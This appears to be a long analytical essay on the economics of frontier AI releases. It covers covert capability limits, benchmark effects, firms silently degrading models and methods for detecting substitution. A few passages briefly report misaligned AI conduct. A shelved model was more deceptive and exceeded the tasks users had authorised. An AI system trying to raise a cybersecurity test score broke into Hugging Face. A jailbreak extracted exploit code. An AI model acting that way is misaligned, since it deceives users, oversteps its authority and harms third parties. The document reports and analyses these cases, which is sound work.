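Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 were covert, so an AI researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the question was hard or Anthropic had weakened the reply. This uncertainty damaged the trust of many more people than the limits directly affected. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported protests from safety researchers as well as critics of Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolistic behaviour.

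Anthropic backed down a day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, and by 11 June the company had rewritten the system card. Requests that triggered this classifier would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as requests about hacking did. Anthropic warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests while it refined the classifiers.

The protests led Anthropic to change how it limited the model, but it kept a limit. Anthropic said it limited Fable 5 because the model might speed up other developers whose safeguards were weaker than its own. That reason is hard to separate from an ordinary wish to hold back competitors. Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, however careful those customers were, which suggests that safety wasn't the only motive. But a company that cared only about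 hindering rivals would have had little reason to publish the limit.

### What the safeguards did to test scores

The system card gives scores for both versions on a few benchmarks, which show how much of the new model's improvement reached the public. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, Terminal-Bench whether it can complete tasks by typing commands, and OSWorld whether it can operate a computer. The last column gives the share of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 that Fable 5 kept.

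| Benchmark | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Lead kept by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6 | 95.0 | 95.5 | 93% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 83.4 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.7 | 84.3 | 88.0 | 30% |

On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 in 20.9 percent of the trials. If those trials had been typical, Fable 5 would have kept about 79 percent of its lead over Opus 4.8 and scored nearly 87. It lost much more of the lead than that, probably because the fallbacks were concentrated in tasks where the new model had the biggest advantage, or because switching models partway through hurt performance. Chance may also explain some of the gap, since the benchmark has only 89 tasks.

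Refusals lowered Fable 5's test scores much more in some subjects than in others. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored the model once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Its overall score fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. On GPQA Diamond, an exam in physics, chemistry and biology, its score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, dropping it from second place to 94th. A programmer and a biochemist could therefore pay the same price for Fable 5 in June and get products of very different quality.

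Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks with checkable results. It passed 22.8 percent of those it completed alone, while Opus 4.8 passed 15.8 percent. With its fallbacks included, Fable 5 passed 22.0 percent, behind the 24.0 percent of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The safeguards therefore reduced Anthropic's advantage over a rival, at least on this test. But Fable 5 still came first on Artificial Analysis's index with its fallbacks included, so it raised the public frontier even in its restricted form.

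### Nineteen days off the market

Three days after the launch, the US government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the weakness. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying this standard to every company would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The company later tested the Amazon examples on weaker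 models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model it tried could write the same attack code, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the withdrawal removed much useful capability from the market but very little dangerous capability.

Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Bove (2026) called this a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. While Fable 5 was off sale, the best SWE-bench Pro score among the publicly available models in Anthropic's comparison fell from Fable 5's 80 percent to Opus 4.8's 69.2 percent.

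Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier that lowered the quality users received. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but Anthropic admitted that it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of worse performance within days.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the June order as the first government intervention to lead to the suspension of general access to a model. The government also required a limited preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. Competition didn't cause either restriction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that the chiefs of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves all published proposals for regulating frontier models within the same five weeks. A rule that applies to every company harms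 each of them less than a rule that applies to only one, because customers can't leave for an exempt rival.

### A model that failed its safety tests

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model, after internal tests. It had planned to release the model in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

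Anthropic could use a classifier to keep hackers away from Fable 5's most dangerous skills because it could recognise the kinds of request that called for them. A classifier wouldn't easily have solved OpenAI's problem, because a model that deceives its users might do so during any request. OpenAI could retrain the model or wait for the next one, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Withholding an unreliable model may also have helped OpenAI commercially. Companies want agents that can work unsupervised with their software and data, and they could switch to a competitor if an agent exceeded its instructions. We therefore can't infer from the decision how much revenue OpenAI would give up for safety alone.

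Firms sometimes release a model despite a bad test result. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, its tests found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. The company changed the standing instructions the model receives in its chat app, which it said largely solved the problem, and released the model on schedule.

### Why a leader might keep its best model to itself

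A strong model can help its developer build the next one. If the developer also sells access, its rivals can use the model in their own research or train their models on its answers. Suppose a leading company is six months ahead, and its best model lets researchers do fifteen months' work in a year. If the company keeps the model to itself while its rivals progress at the ordinary pace, its lead grows to nine months after a year. If it sells access and the rivals get the same benefit, its lead stays at six months. At worst for the leader, a rival uses the newest model to train an even better one, without having paid to develop any of the models that led up to it.

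This is probably the strongest argument that competition could widen the gap between the frontier and the public frontier. But a firm that keeps a model secret gives up revenue that would help pay for research. Secrecy also helps the firm little if a rival has a model nearly as strong. In the example, a rival whose own model lets it do fourteen months' work in a year would fall only one month further behind the leader each year.

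By Anthropic's account, the advantage from using the best model internally was still modest in June 2026. Its staff had used Mythos 5 extensively before launch, but the system card says that the model wasn't close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers, and that AI hadn't produced a sustained doubling of the company's rate of progress. The case for secrecy gets stronger as models get better at research.

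Anthropic also found a cheaper way to deny rivals help. It restricted only requests about building frontier models, so it could sell Fable 5 to nearly everyone and lose very little revenue. A separate classifier for distillation similarly sent suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities to Opus 4.8. A firm that can identify the few requests that would help its competitors has much less reason to withhold the whole model. Anthropic kept this arrangement for its next flagship. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, again describes one model in two forms.

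Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI and opposes slowing down, objected that Anthropic had its priorities backwards. In posts that Willison reproduced, he argued that a company that wants to slow down self-improving AI should stop using its own top model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He claimed that the frontier would then stand still by definition. That doesn't follow, because a company in second place could use the model to overtake the leader, which would move the frontier. But he was right that Anthropic's policy left the leader free to continue while making it harder for others to catch up, so the policy could protect Anthropic's lead without slowing the frontier.

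### Waiting for a larger improvement

A firm may also have an improved model ready and decide that the improvement is too small to release. Zhang and colleagues work out when this pays. Suppose a firm's unreleased capability grows steadily, and each release has a fixed cost for evaluation, safety work and setting up the new model for customers. The firm should release once its unreleased model is ahead of the released one by the amount Δ at which

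g × G′(Δ) = r × [G(Δ) − rF]

Here g is how fast the unreleased capability grows, G(Δ) is the extra yearly profit from a release, G′(Δ) is how quickly that profit rises as the improvement gets larger, r is the interest rate and F is the fixed cost. If the firm waits slightly longer, it can release a better model and earn more in every later year, but it forgoes the extra profit until then. The equation gives the point where these two effects balance.

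Firms profit from waiting at first because small improvements win few customers. The table uses the demand estimate from OpenRouter, where one standard deviation is about a year of progress at the frontier. It assumes that a firm starts with 5 percent of the market and replaces its model at the same price while its rivals make no changes.

| Improvement (standard deviations) | Market share | Share added by the latest half step |
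|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | |
| 0.5 | 17% | 12 points |
| 1.0 | 45% | 28 points |
| 1.5 | 76% | 31 points |
| 2.0 | 93% | 16 points |

An improvement of 0.1 would add about 1.5 points. The returns grow at first, then shrink as the firm runs out of customers to win. The firm therefore saves up small gains but eventually releases them.

Real rivals keep improving their models, so a firm that waits loses much more than the formula implies. A leading developer that released nothing for a year would lose about seven eighths of its share on OpenRouter. Release records also suggest that firms don't wait long. Zhang and colleagues followed the best-selling model of each of four developers and found that the developer released between seven and nineteen successors while that model was on sale. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after only a week.

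A higher fixed cost per release makes a firm wait for a larger improvement before releasing a model. Longer safety tests or a government review would therefore tend to produce fewer releases, with a bigger improvement in each. The best public models would trail firms' internal models for longer, but buyers would still eventually get the accumulated improvements.

### What pushes firms to release

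The opposite danger is that a firm releases a model too soon because it's afraid of coming second. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, analyses two firms whose models improve the longer they work on them. A firm that releases at time t earns

e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s

where q(t) is the model's quality at release, v is what customers will pay for that quality, and s is the firm's market share, which is larger for whichever firm releases first. The term e^(−rt) reduces the value of profit that arrives later. A single firm would wait until further improvement was no longer worth the delay. With a rival, each firm wants to go slightly earlier than the other, and the release date moves forward until going first is worth no more than coming second.

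These invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Quality rises each year by 63 percent of its remaining distance to a ceiling, customers pay in proportion to quality, and the interest rate is 10 percent.

| Market | First release | Quality, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | 2.4 years | 91% |
| Two firms, 60% for the first | 8.6 months | 51% |
| Two firms, 75% for the first | 3.4 months | 25% |

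In this theory, competition leads a firm to sell a worse model than it would have if it had taken its time, though customers get a model much sooner. Qi has both firms releasing at the early date. But by the paper's formula, a firm whose rival has just released would earn more if it kept working until the 2.4-year mark, so competition rushes only the firm that releases first.

The theory also implies that a compulsory waiting period can backfire. If the government made firms wait three months after declaring a model finished, the firm in the 60 percent case would still release at 8.6 months, but it would have stopped work at 5.6 months with a quality of 37 percent. This result depends on Qi's assumption that nobody can improve the model during the wait. Anthropic trained a new classifier while Fable 5 was off the market, so that assumption can fail. A minimum standard works better in the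 theory because a firm can meet it only by doing more work.

Qi's argument may not describe frontier AI well, for two reasons. It assumes that a better model does less harm. That fits bugs and false answers, but Anthropic worried about Mythos 5 because it was so capable. The advantage of going first may also be small, at least among customers who can switch easily, since a typical frontier model on OpenRouter loses half its share in twelve weeks.

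Still, companies have changed their safety policies for the reason Qi describes. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training or delay releases when its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival labs carried on. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, already allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment.

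Under a clause like this, one careless company can lower the standard for the others, which would put more capable and riskier models on sale. This kind of competition therefore discourages withholding, but it doesn't always prevent it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners just two months after it dropped its promise.

### The calls to "pace the frontier"

If each company releases its models because the others will, they might all prefer an agreement to slow down together. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary.

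Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. It also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was shaken when an AI system trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused its own training as a result, and Altman said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

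In mid-September, Amodei published a plan for a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced models, and Altman supported it. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within hours of it. Nolan asked what had happened to the slowdown.

The companies presented the new models as cheaper counterparts to the flagships they were already selling. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 performed at the level of Fable 5.1, and OpenAI described its releases as a version of Astra for everyday work. By that account, neither company had advanced the frontier, and Nolan agreed that these weren't frontier models. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 5.5 was its first release since Amodei's call. It said it had tested the model's alignment more rigorously than that of any earlier model and had given it the same level of safeguards as Fable 5.1.

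The scores support the companies on this point. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, a week later, scored slightly below Astra. Neither man had promised to slow down alone, either. But a slowdown that covers only the most capable models lets firms compete over everything below them, and cheaper models bring in revenue that can pay for the next flagship. Such a slowdown could keep the frontier from advancing for a time while the models that most people use continued to improve.

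## When firms weaken a model without saying so

Buyers can punish a company for selling a weaker model only if they notice. They can compare two named models on a public benchmark, but they cannot easily check whether the model they pay for today is the one they had last month. The public learned of Anthropic's silent limit on Fable 5 because the company had described it in the system card. A company that disclosed nothing might have kept such a limit hidden for much longer.

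### Lemons and reputations

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how quality can fall when sellers know how good their products are and buyers don't. In his main example, used cars, a buyer who can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only for an average one. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, and buyers offer even less. Akerlof also pointed out that sellers who can choose their quality have a reason to cut it, because a good product mostly improves the reputation of the whole market rather than the seller's own.

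Suppose many companies sell an AI model under the same name. Serving the full version costs 12 per customer, and customers value it at 30. A weaker version costs 2, and customers value it at 10. If half of the companies secretly serve the weaker version, customers can't tell which one they are getting and will pay up to 20. An honest company then earns 8 per customer and a dishonest one earns 18. Once every company has switched, customers pay only 10, and a company that went back to the full version would lose 2 per customer. The market then supplies only the weaker version, which creates a net value of 8 per customer instead of the 18 that the full version would have created.

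Most markets don't end up like this, and Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained why in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). Satisfied customers come back, so a firm that cheats them gives up future sales. In a simple version of their argument, cheating pays when

s > q × L

Here s is what the firm saves by cheating a customer, q is the probability that the customer leaves as a result, and L is the future profit the firm loses if the customer leaves. Klein and Leffler assumed that all customers find out and leave, so q is 1.

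With AI, q may be small. Say a subscriber brings in $6 of profit a month and would stay another 25 months, so L is $150, ignoring interest. If weakening the model for a month saves $3, cheating pays as long as the chance of losing the subscriber is below 2 percent. If a price war then cuts the profit to $1.50 a month, L falls to $37.50, and cheating pays as long as that chance is below 8 percent. When the price only just covers the cost, the firm has no future profit to lose, so it has no reason to stay honest.

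Klein and Leffler concluded that buyers who want reliable quality have to pay more than it costs to provide. The price competition that Bertrand described would therefore put quality at risk in a market where buyers can't easily see it. The theory also suggests that a little-known company reselling someone else's model is more likely to cheat than a big developer, because it has much less to lose. The big developers probably charge well above their running costs and have famous names to protect.

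### What a busy provider saves, and what it doesn't

Secretly weakening a model is more tempting when computing power is scarce, because a company can use whatever it saves on one customer to serve another. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes an industry-wide shortage in spring 2026 that was causing outages and price increases. A busy provider can make people wait, charge them more, or use less computing power on each request. To use less, it can switch to a smaller model, reduce reasoning effort, or shorten the context, which is the text the model can take into account at once. It can also store the model's weights less precisely (quantization) so that the model runs faster.

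Doing less work per request may not free any capacity, because people who get a bad answer often ask again. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) gives an example with two versions of a model. The strong version takes 100 milliseconds per request and never fails. The weak one takes 60 milliseconds and uses half as much power, but 60 percent of its answers fail, and 80 percent of users try again after a failure. The chance that a request leads to a retry is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the average task takes 1/(1 − 0.48), or about 1.92, attempts.

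| Per task | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1 | 1.92 |
| Computing time | 100 ms | 115 ms |
| Energy | 400 joules | 231 joules |

The weak version uses 42 percent less energy per task but 15 percent more capacity. A company that counted the cost of each request would think it was saving both energy and capacity.

The mistake does the most harm when demand surges. Sanabria imagines a data centre that can run 3,000 requests at once, enough for the strong version to answer 30,000 a second. When 33,300 a second arrive, the queue grows by 3,300 every second. The operator switches everyone to the weak version, which can answer 50,000 a second, but users immediately resend 24,000 of those requests. The queue now grows by 7,300 a second, more than twice as fast as before, and another 6,000 users a second give up.

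The weak version can also stay in place after the rush ends. At the normal 20,000 requests a second, the strong version has about 2,000 requests running at any moment, and the weak one about 2,300. If the operator brings back the strong version only when that number drops below 2,200, the weak version will stay in place at normal traffic.

These results hold only if the substitute model is very bad. With the same speeds and the same share of people retrying, the weak version uses more capacity only if more than half of its answers fail. If 20 percent fail, a task takes about 71 milliseconds, and the company frees 29 percent of its capacity. Secretly switching people to a decent smaller model would therefore usually free up capacity.

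Weakening a model without saying so works best on customers who don't mind. In Sanabria's example, the data centre copes with the rush if it gives the weak version only to the 30 percent of users with easy tasks, such as sorting data into a table, where 5 percent of answers fail. His general rule is to weaken the service first for customers whose retries and cancellations cost the company least per unit of capacity freed. That is sensible if those customers are served just as well. But a customer who believes a wrong answer won't retry or cancel either, so the company wouldn't see the damage in its figures.

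Sanabria's paper presents a theory with illustrative numbers. He writes as if busy providers routinely weaken their service, but the paper doesn't show that any named company does this secretly. Evidence of that has to come from particular cases.

### Anthropic's two postmortems

Anthropic has twice published a postmortem, a detailed account of what went wrong, after weeks of complaints that Claude had got worse. In September 2025, *A postmortem of three recent issues* blamed three overlapping bugs.

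The most widespread bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs, which gave worse answers. It affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests from 5 August. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users repeatedly got worse answers while others saw nothing unusual.

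Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens, which sometimes left out the most probable one.

Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check this, but the symptoms fit its account. Adding stray Thai text to answers would save a company no money. The shortcut did save computing, but nobody intended it to drop the best token, and Anthropic replaced it with the exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

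Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) describes a case that is less clear-cut because all three of its causes began as deliberate changes.

| Change to Claude Code | In force | Stated purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits, and usage limits that lasted longer | Users found it less intelligent |
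| Old reasoning deleted from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Quicker and cheaper restarts | A bug deleted reasoning again at every later turn |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers from the new Opus 4.7 | Coding got worse, with a 3 percent drop on one test |

Anthropic chose a lower default effort knowing that it would make answers slightly worse. It told users in a message inside the product, so the reduction was visible, like the effort settings that other companies announce. Most people kept the new default.

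The deletion bug erased Claude's record of why it was doing things. It is unlikely to have been a secret way to save money, because it also stopped Anthropic from reusing stored input, so each request took more computing. Anthropic thinks this is why some customers reached their usage limits so quickly. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it ran a wider set of tests and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did.

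All three changes made the model read or write less. Trying to save time and tokens made the code worse, though nobody at Anthropic seems to have wanted that. Pressure to cut costs can lower quality without any intention to cheat. The complaints about Claude Code were justified, though people were probably wrong to suspect a secret plan.

Anthropic did lose customers over the episode. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks." Some users said Anthropic had "gaslit" them by responding as if nothing was wrong. The company reset every subscriber's usage limits as compensation. It published its postmortem on the day OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, a competing model that unhappy customers could switch to.

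### OpenAI's shorter explanations

OpenAI also faced a wave of complaints in autumn 2025, about its programming tool, Codex. A team investigated full-time for a week, and its leader, Thibault Sottiaux, published the results under his nickname, Tibo. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported no single large cause. The team's checks included testing each type of hardware and looking at whether the number of users who came back each hour varied with the hardware that served them. Some older machines gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI removed them. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

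Quality also fell in long sessions because of compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. Accuracy dropped with each compaction, and more sessions were using the feature, so Codex could seem to get worse over a few weeks without any change to the model.

OpenAI said much less about its next case. On 15 May 2026 Sottiaux acknowledged reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse in Codex, and the next day he said his team had "found and fixed two issues that could explain this degradation" over about 48 hours. Editor J, in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, quotes both posts and notes that OpenAI never explained what the issues were. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), which reproduces the updates from OpenAI's status page, gives no cause either. Editor J calls the issues bugs, but Sottiaux doesn't in the quoted posts. They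 may well have been bugs, since OpenAI fixed them within about a day of acknowledging the reports, but we can't rule out that OpenAI had cut costs too far.

An outside test found little lasting damage. Stet's *GPT-5.5 High Regression Check on GraphQL-go-tools* (2026) compared the model's work on the same 21 programming tasks on 5 May and 18 May. The model solved 19 and then 18, and its average score from an automated code reviewer rose slightly. The number of solutions that met a stricter test, matching what the human programmers had intended, fell from 14 to 12. Four tasks had got worse and two had got better, which looks a lot like chance. The second run came after OpenAI's fix, so it doesn't show how bad the model was during those 48 hours.

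The closest example of a hidden saving came that July. The blog post *The 272K Reality* (2026) reports that Codex users found GPT-5.6 Sol's usable context had been cut from 353,400 tokens to 258,400 without any announcement, while the published specification was 1.05 million. Around the same time, the average request time rose from 18 seconds to 59. The post attributes both problems to the limits of OpenAI's infrastructure. The 27 percent cut in context doesn't affect short jobs, but it makes compaction start sooner, and OpenAI's own tests had shown that compaction makes the model less accurate. A context limit is a setting, so somebody probably chose to lower it. But this is an outsider's account, and the cut may not have been made to save money.

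*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) is a separate test that gives leading models about a hundred everyday tasks once a day, for less than $50 a run. In its first trial, from 20 to 28 July, GPT-5.6 Sol's results also suggested that the model might have got worse within days. The paper links this to changes in the model that OpenAI reported on X on 29 July.

### How far to believe complaints

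Users often accuse AI companies of secretly weakening models, usually without a controlled comparison. The person who started the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* admitted having no solid evidence. In another thread, *5.6 SOL should be renamed 5.6 SOL drift edition*, most of the anger was about OpenAI replacing GPT-5.5 with a new version that some programmers liked less. The replacement may be a real loss for them, but OpenAI didn't hide it. Others there were delighted with the GPT-5.6 models.

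Ordinary variation can also look like decline. When Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran their test every day in the second half of August 2026, scores varied enough from day to day that the top three models kept swapping places in the ranking. A user who gets worse results from a model one day may be seeing only this variation.

Still, in both of Anthropic's cases the complaints described real problems that the company's own tests had missed. In 2025 the tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. In 2026 neither the tests nor the staff's daily use reproduced the problem at first, partly because an unrelated experiment suppressed the deletion bug on their machines.

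Akerlof's theory assumes that the seller knows how good the product is. AI companies sometimes don't, and fear of losing customers can't prevent a decline they haven't noticed. It can only push them to look harder for problems, as both companies did after the complaints. Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, and to test every change to the tool's standing instructions on each model.

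### Telling a change from a decline

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, is the best-known early study of this question. They gave GPT-4 the same tasks in March and June 2023, and its accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84 percent to 51 percent. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues still cite this result as a decline in performance.

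The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a model's behaviour can change without any loss of ability. The study's first version had asked only about numbers that were prime. They found that GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" in March and "not prime" in June, so its usual guess had changed, but it had never been good at the task. On a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, always giving the same answer scores 50 percent, so the June result of 51 percent shows only that GPT-4 wasn't working the answer out. The March result of 84 percent is harder to dismiss. But GPT-4 had also become less likely to reason step by step when asked, and a different prompt might have reversed that change in behaviour too.

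Later researchers mostly asked the easier question of whether an API is still serving the same model. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) that sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers differ from each other more than answers within each set do. They tested 31 APIs serving Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 gave a different pattern of answers from Meta's own weights. Compression could cause the difference, but so could harmless software changes, and the test alone can't show whether the answers are worse.

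A provider can make it very hard to detect that it has substituted one model for another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines methods such as compressing the model, swapping only a random share of requests, or recognising benchmark questions and answering those with the real model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that one detection method can tell 42 models apart with over 95 percent accuracy by asking eight well-chosen questions, but that tests based only on a model's answers are unreliable when the substitution is subtle.

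Suppose the real model gets 90 percent of questions right, a cheaper one gets 70 percent, and the provider sends a tenth of requests to the cheaper one. Accuracy falls to 88 percent. A tester would need about 3,800 fresh questions before the change and another 3,800 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop at the usual significance level. Stet's 21 tasks could have detected a collapse in accuracy, but not a two-point drop.

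*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to detect when a provider sends a few requests to another model. Honest providers use different settings, such as how much randomness they allow, and these shift all of a model's answers a little. Substituting another model on a few requests leaves most answers unchanged but adds some that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. The method therefore looks for unusual individual answers instead of a change in the average, and it detected substitution even at low rates with a modest number of queries. The tester has to know how likely the advertised model was to write each answer, which is much easier to find out for open-weight models than for closed ones.

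### The companies that host other people's models

Monitoring has also become cheap enough to run all the time. The method that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These wobble slightly from one request to the next, so the method averages several replies from each date and computes

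S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i on the two dates, and n is the number of tokens. It then shuffles the replies between the dates many times. If shuffling rarely gives a difference as large as S, the model has probably changed.

The method can detect a single extra step of training. Checking one API every hour for a year costs about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. But only 23 percent of the APIs that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter return these probabilities.

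The study followed 189 APIs for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which a host has no obvious reason to alter. But most of the APIs in the study served open-weight models, so this doesn't mean that hosts are less honest than developers. Some of the changes may also have come from a host's chips or software. The study does show that most APIs stayed the same for months.

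*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) compared hosts offering nominally the same model and found that its behaviour was much more stable on some than on others. Someone who picks a model by name may therefore get different results depending on the host.

The strongest evidence of outright cheating comes from shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often to people in countries where the developer doesn't offer them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three of these services. Their performance differed from the official API's by up to 47 percent, and they failed 46 percent of the tests that check a model's identity. This is roughly what we would expect from Klein and Leffler's argument, because the sellers have little reputation to lose and customers who can't buy from the developer have few good alternatives. None of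 these studies caught a leading developer secretly selling a cheaper model under a better one's name through its own API, but this is only modest reassurance because closed models are the hardest to check.

### Paying only for quality that someone has checked

One remedy for this secrecy is for a third party to measure quality continuously. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a marketplace that does this for tasks with checkable answers, such as code that must pass automated tests. Providers bid for each request. The marketplace grades every answer and drops any provider whose average score is clearly below the customer's minimum. The lowest bidder among the rest usually gets the request, at a price set by the next-best bid.

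Without the grading, this auction would be an ideal place to cheat, since a provider with a cheaper model could always bid less. The grading has to be patient, though, because a good provider can have a run of bad luck. After m graded answers, the marketplace allows a margin of error of

β = √[ln(2π²Nm² / 3δ) / 2m]

where N is the number of providers and δ is the accepted risk of a mistake. With five providers and a risk of 5 percent, the margin is still 10 percentage points after 1,000 answers. A provider that falls two points short of the minimum could keep winning requests until it had answered about 34,000 of them.

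Rontogiannis and colleagues also assume that each provider's quality stays the same, which would be false if a provider secretly weakened its model. Suppose the minimum is 85 percent, and a provider answers 10,000 requests at 90 percent before secretly switching to a model that scores 70 percent. Its average stays above the minimum for another 3,300 requests, even if the marketplace allows no margin of error. The marketplace could count only recent answers, which would expose the switch sooner, but with fewer answers it would need a wider margin and would miss more small cuts in quality.

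## Which abilities competition rewards and which it neglects

Grading every answer protects quality only on tasks that someone can grade. Tests can check whether code works, but no such test exists for a letter of condolence or advice about leaving a job. A company has limited staff and computing power for training a model, so competition may lead it to improve the abilities that win customers and let others get worse, even as the model's overall score rises.

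### Rewarding one task out of several

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages when they could measure and reward results. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics argued that teachers would then drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

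In the simplest version of the theory, a worker divides attention between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. The burden on the worker, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total, so an hour is equally tiring on either task. If the employer can measure only the second task and pays for each unit of it, the worker spends every hour on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the result is worthless without some of the first task, the employer should pay a fixed wage with no bonus. For example, a new kitchen may be worthless if the builder finishes on time but takes no care. They assume that people don't mind working up to a point, so a builder on a fixed wage still does some work and is willing to divide it sensibly.

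Customers buy whichever AI product seems best to them, which rewards the abilities they can see. They can't pay an AI company a fixed wage, which is one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's two remedies for this problem. The other is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI company could do something similar by selling separate models for coding and for writing.

The theory also covers complementary tasks, where rewarding the measured one improves both. This matters for AI because a model that learns to reason better about code may also write better arguments in prose.

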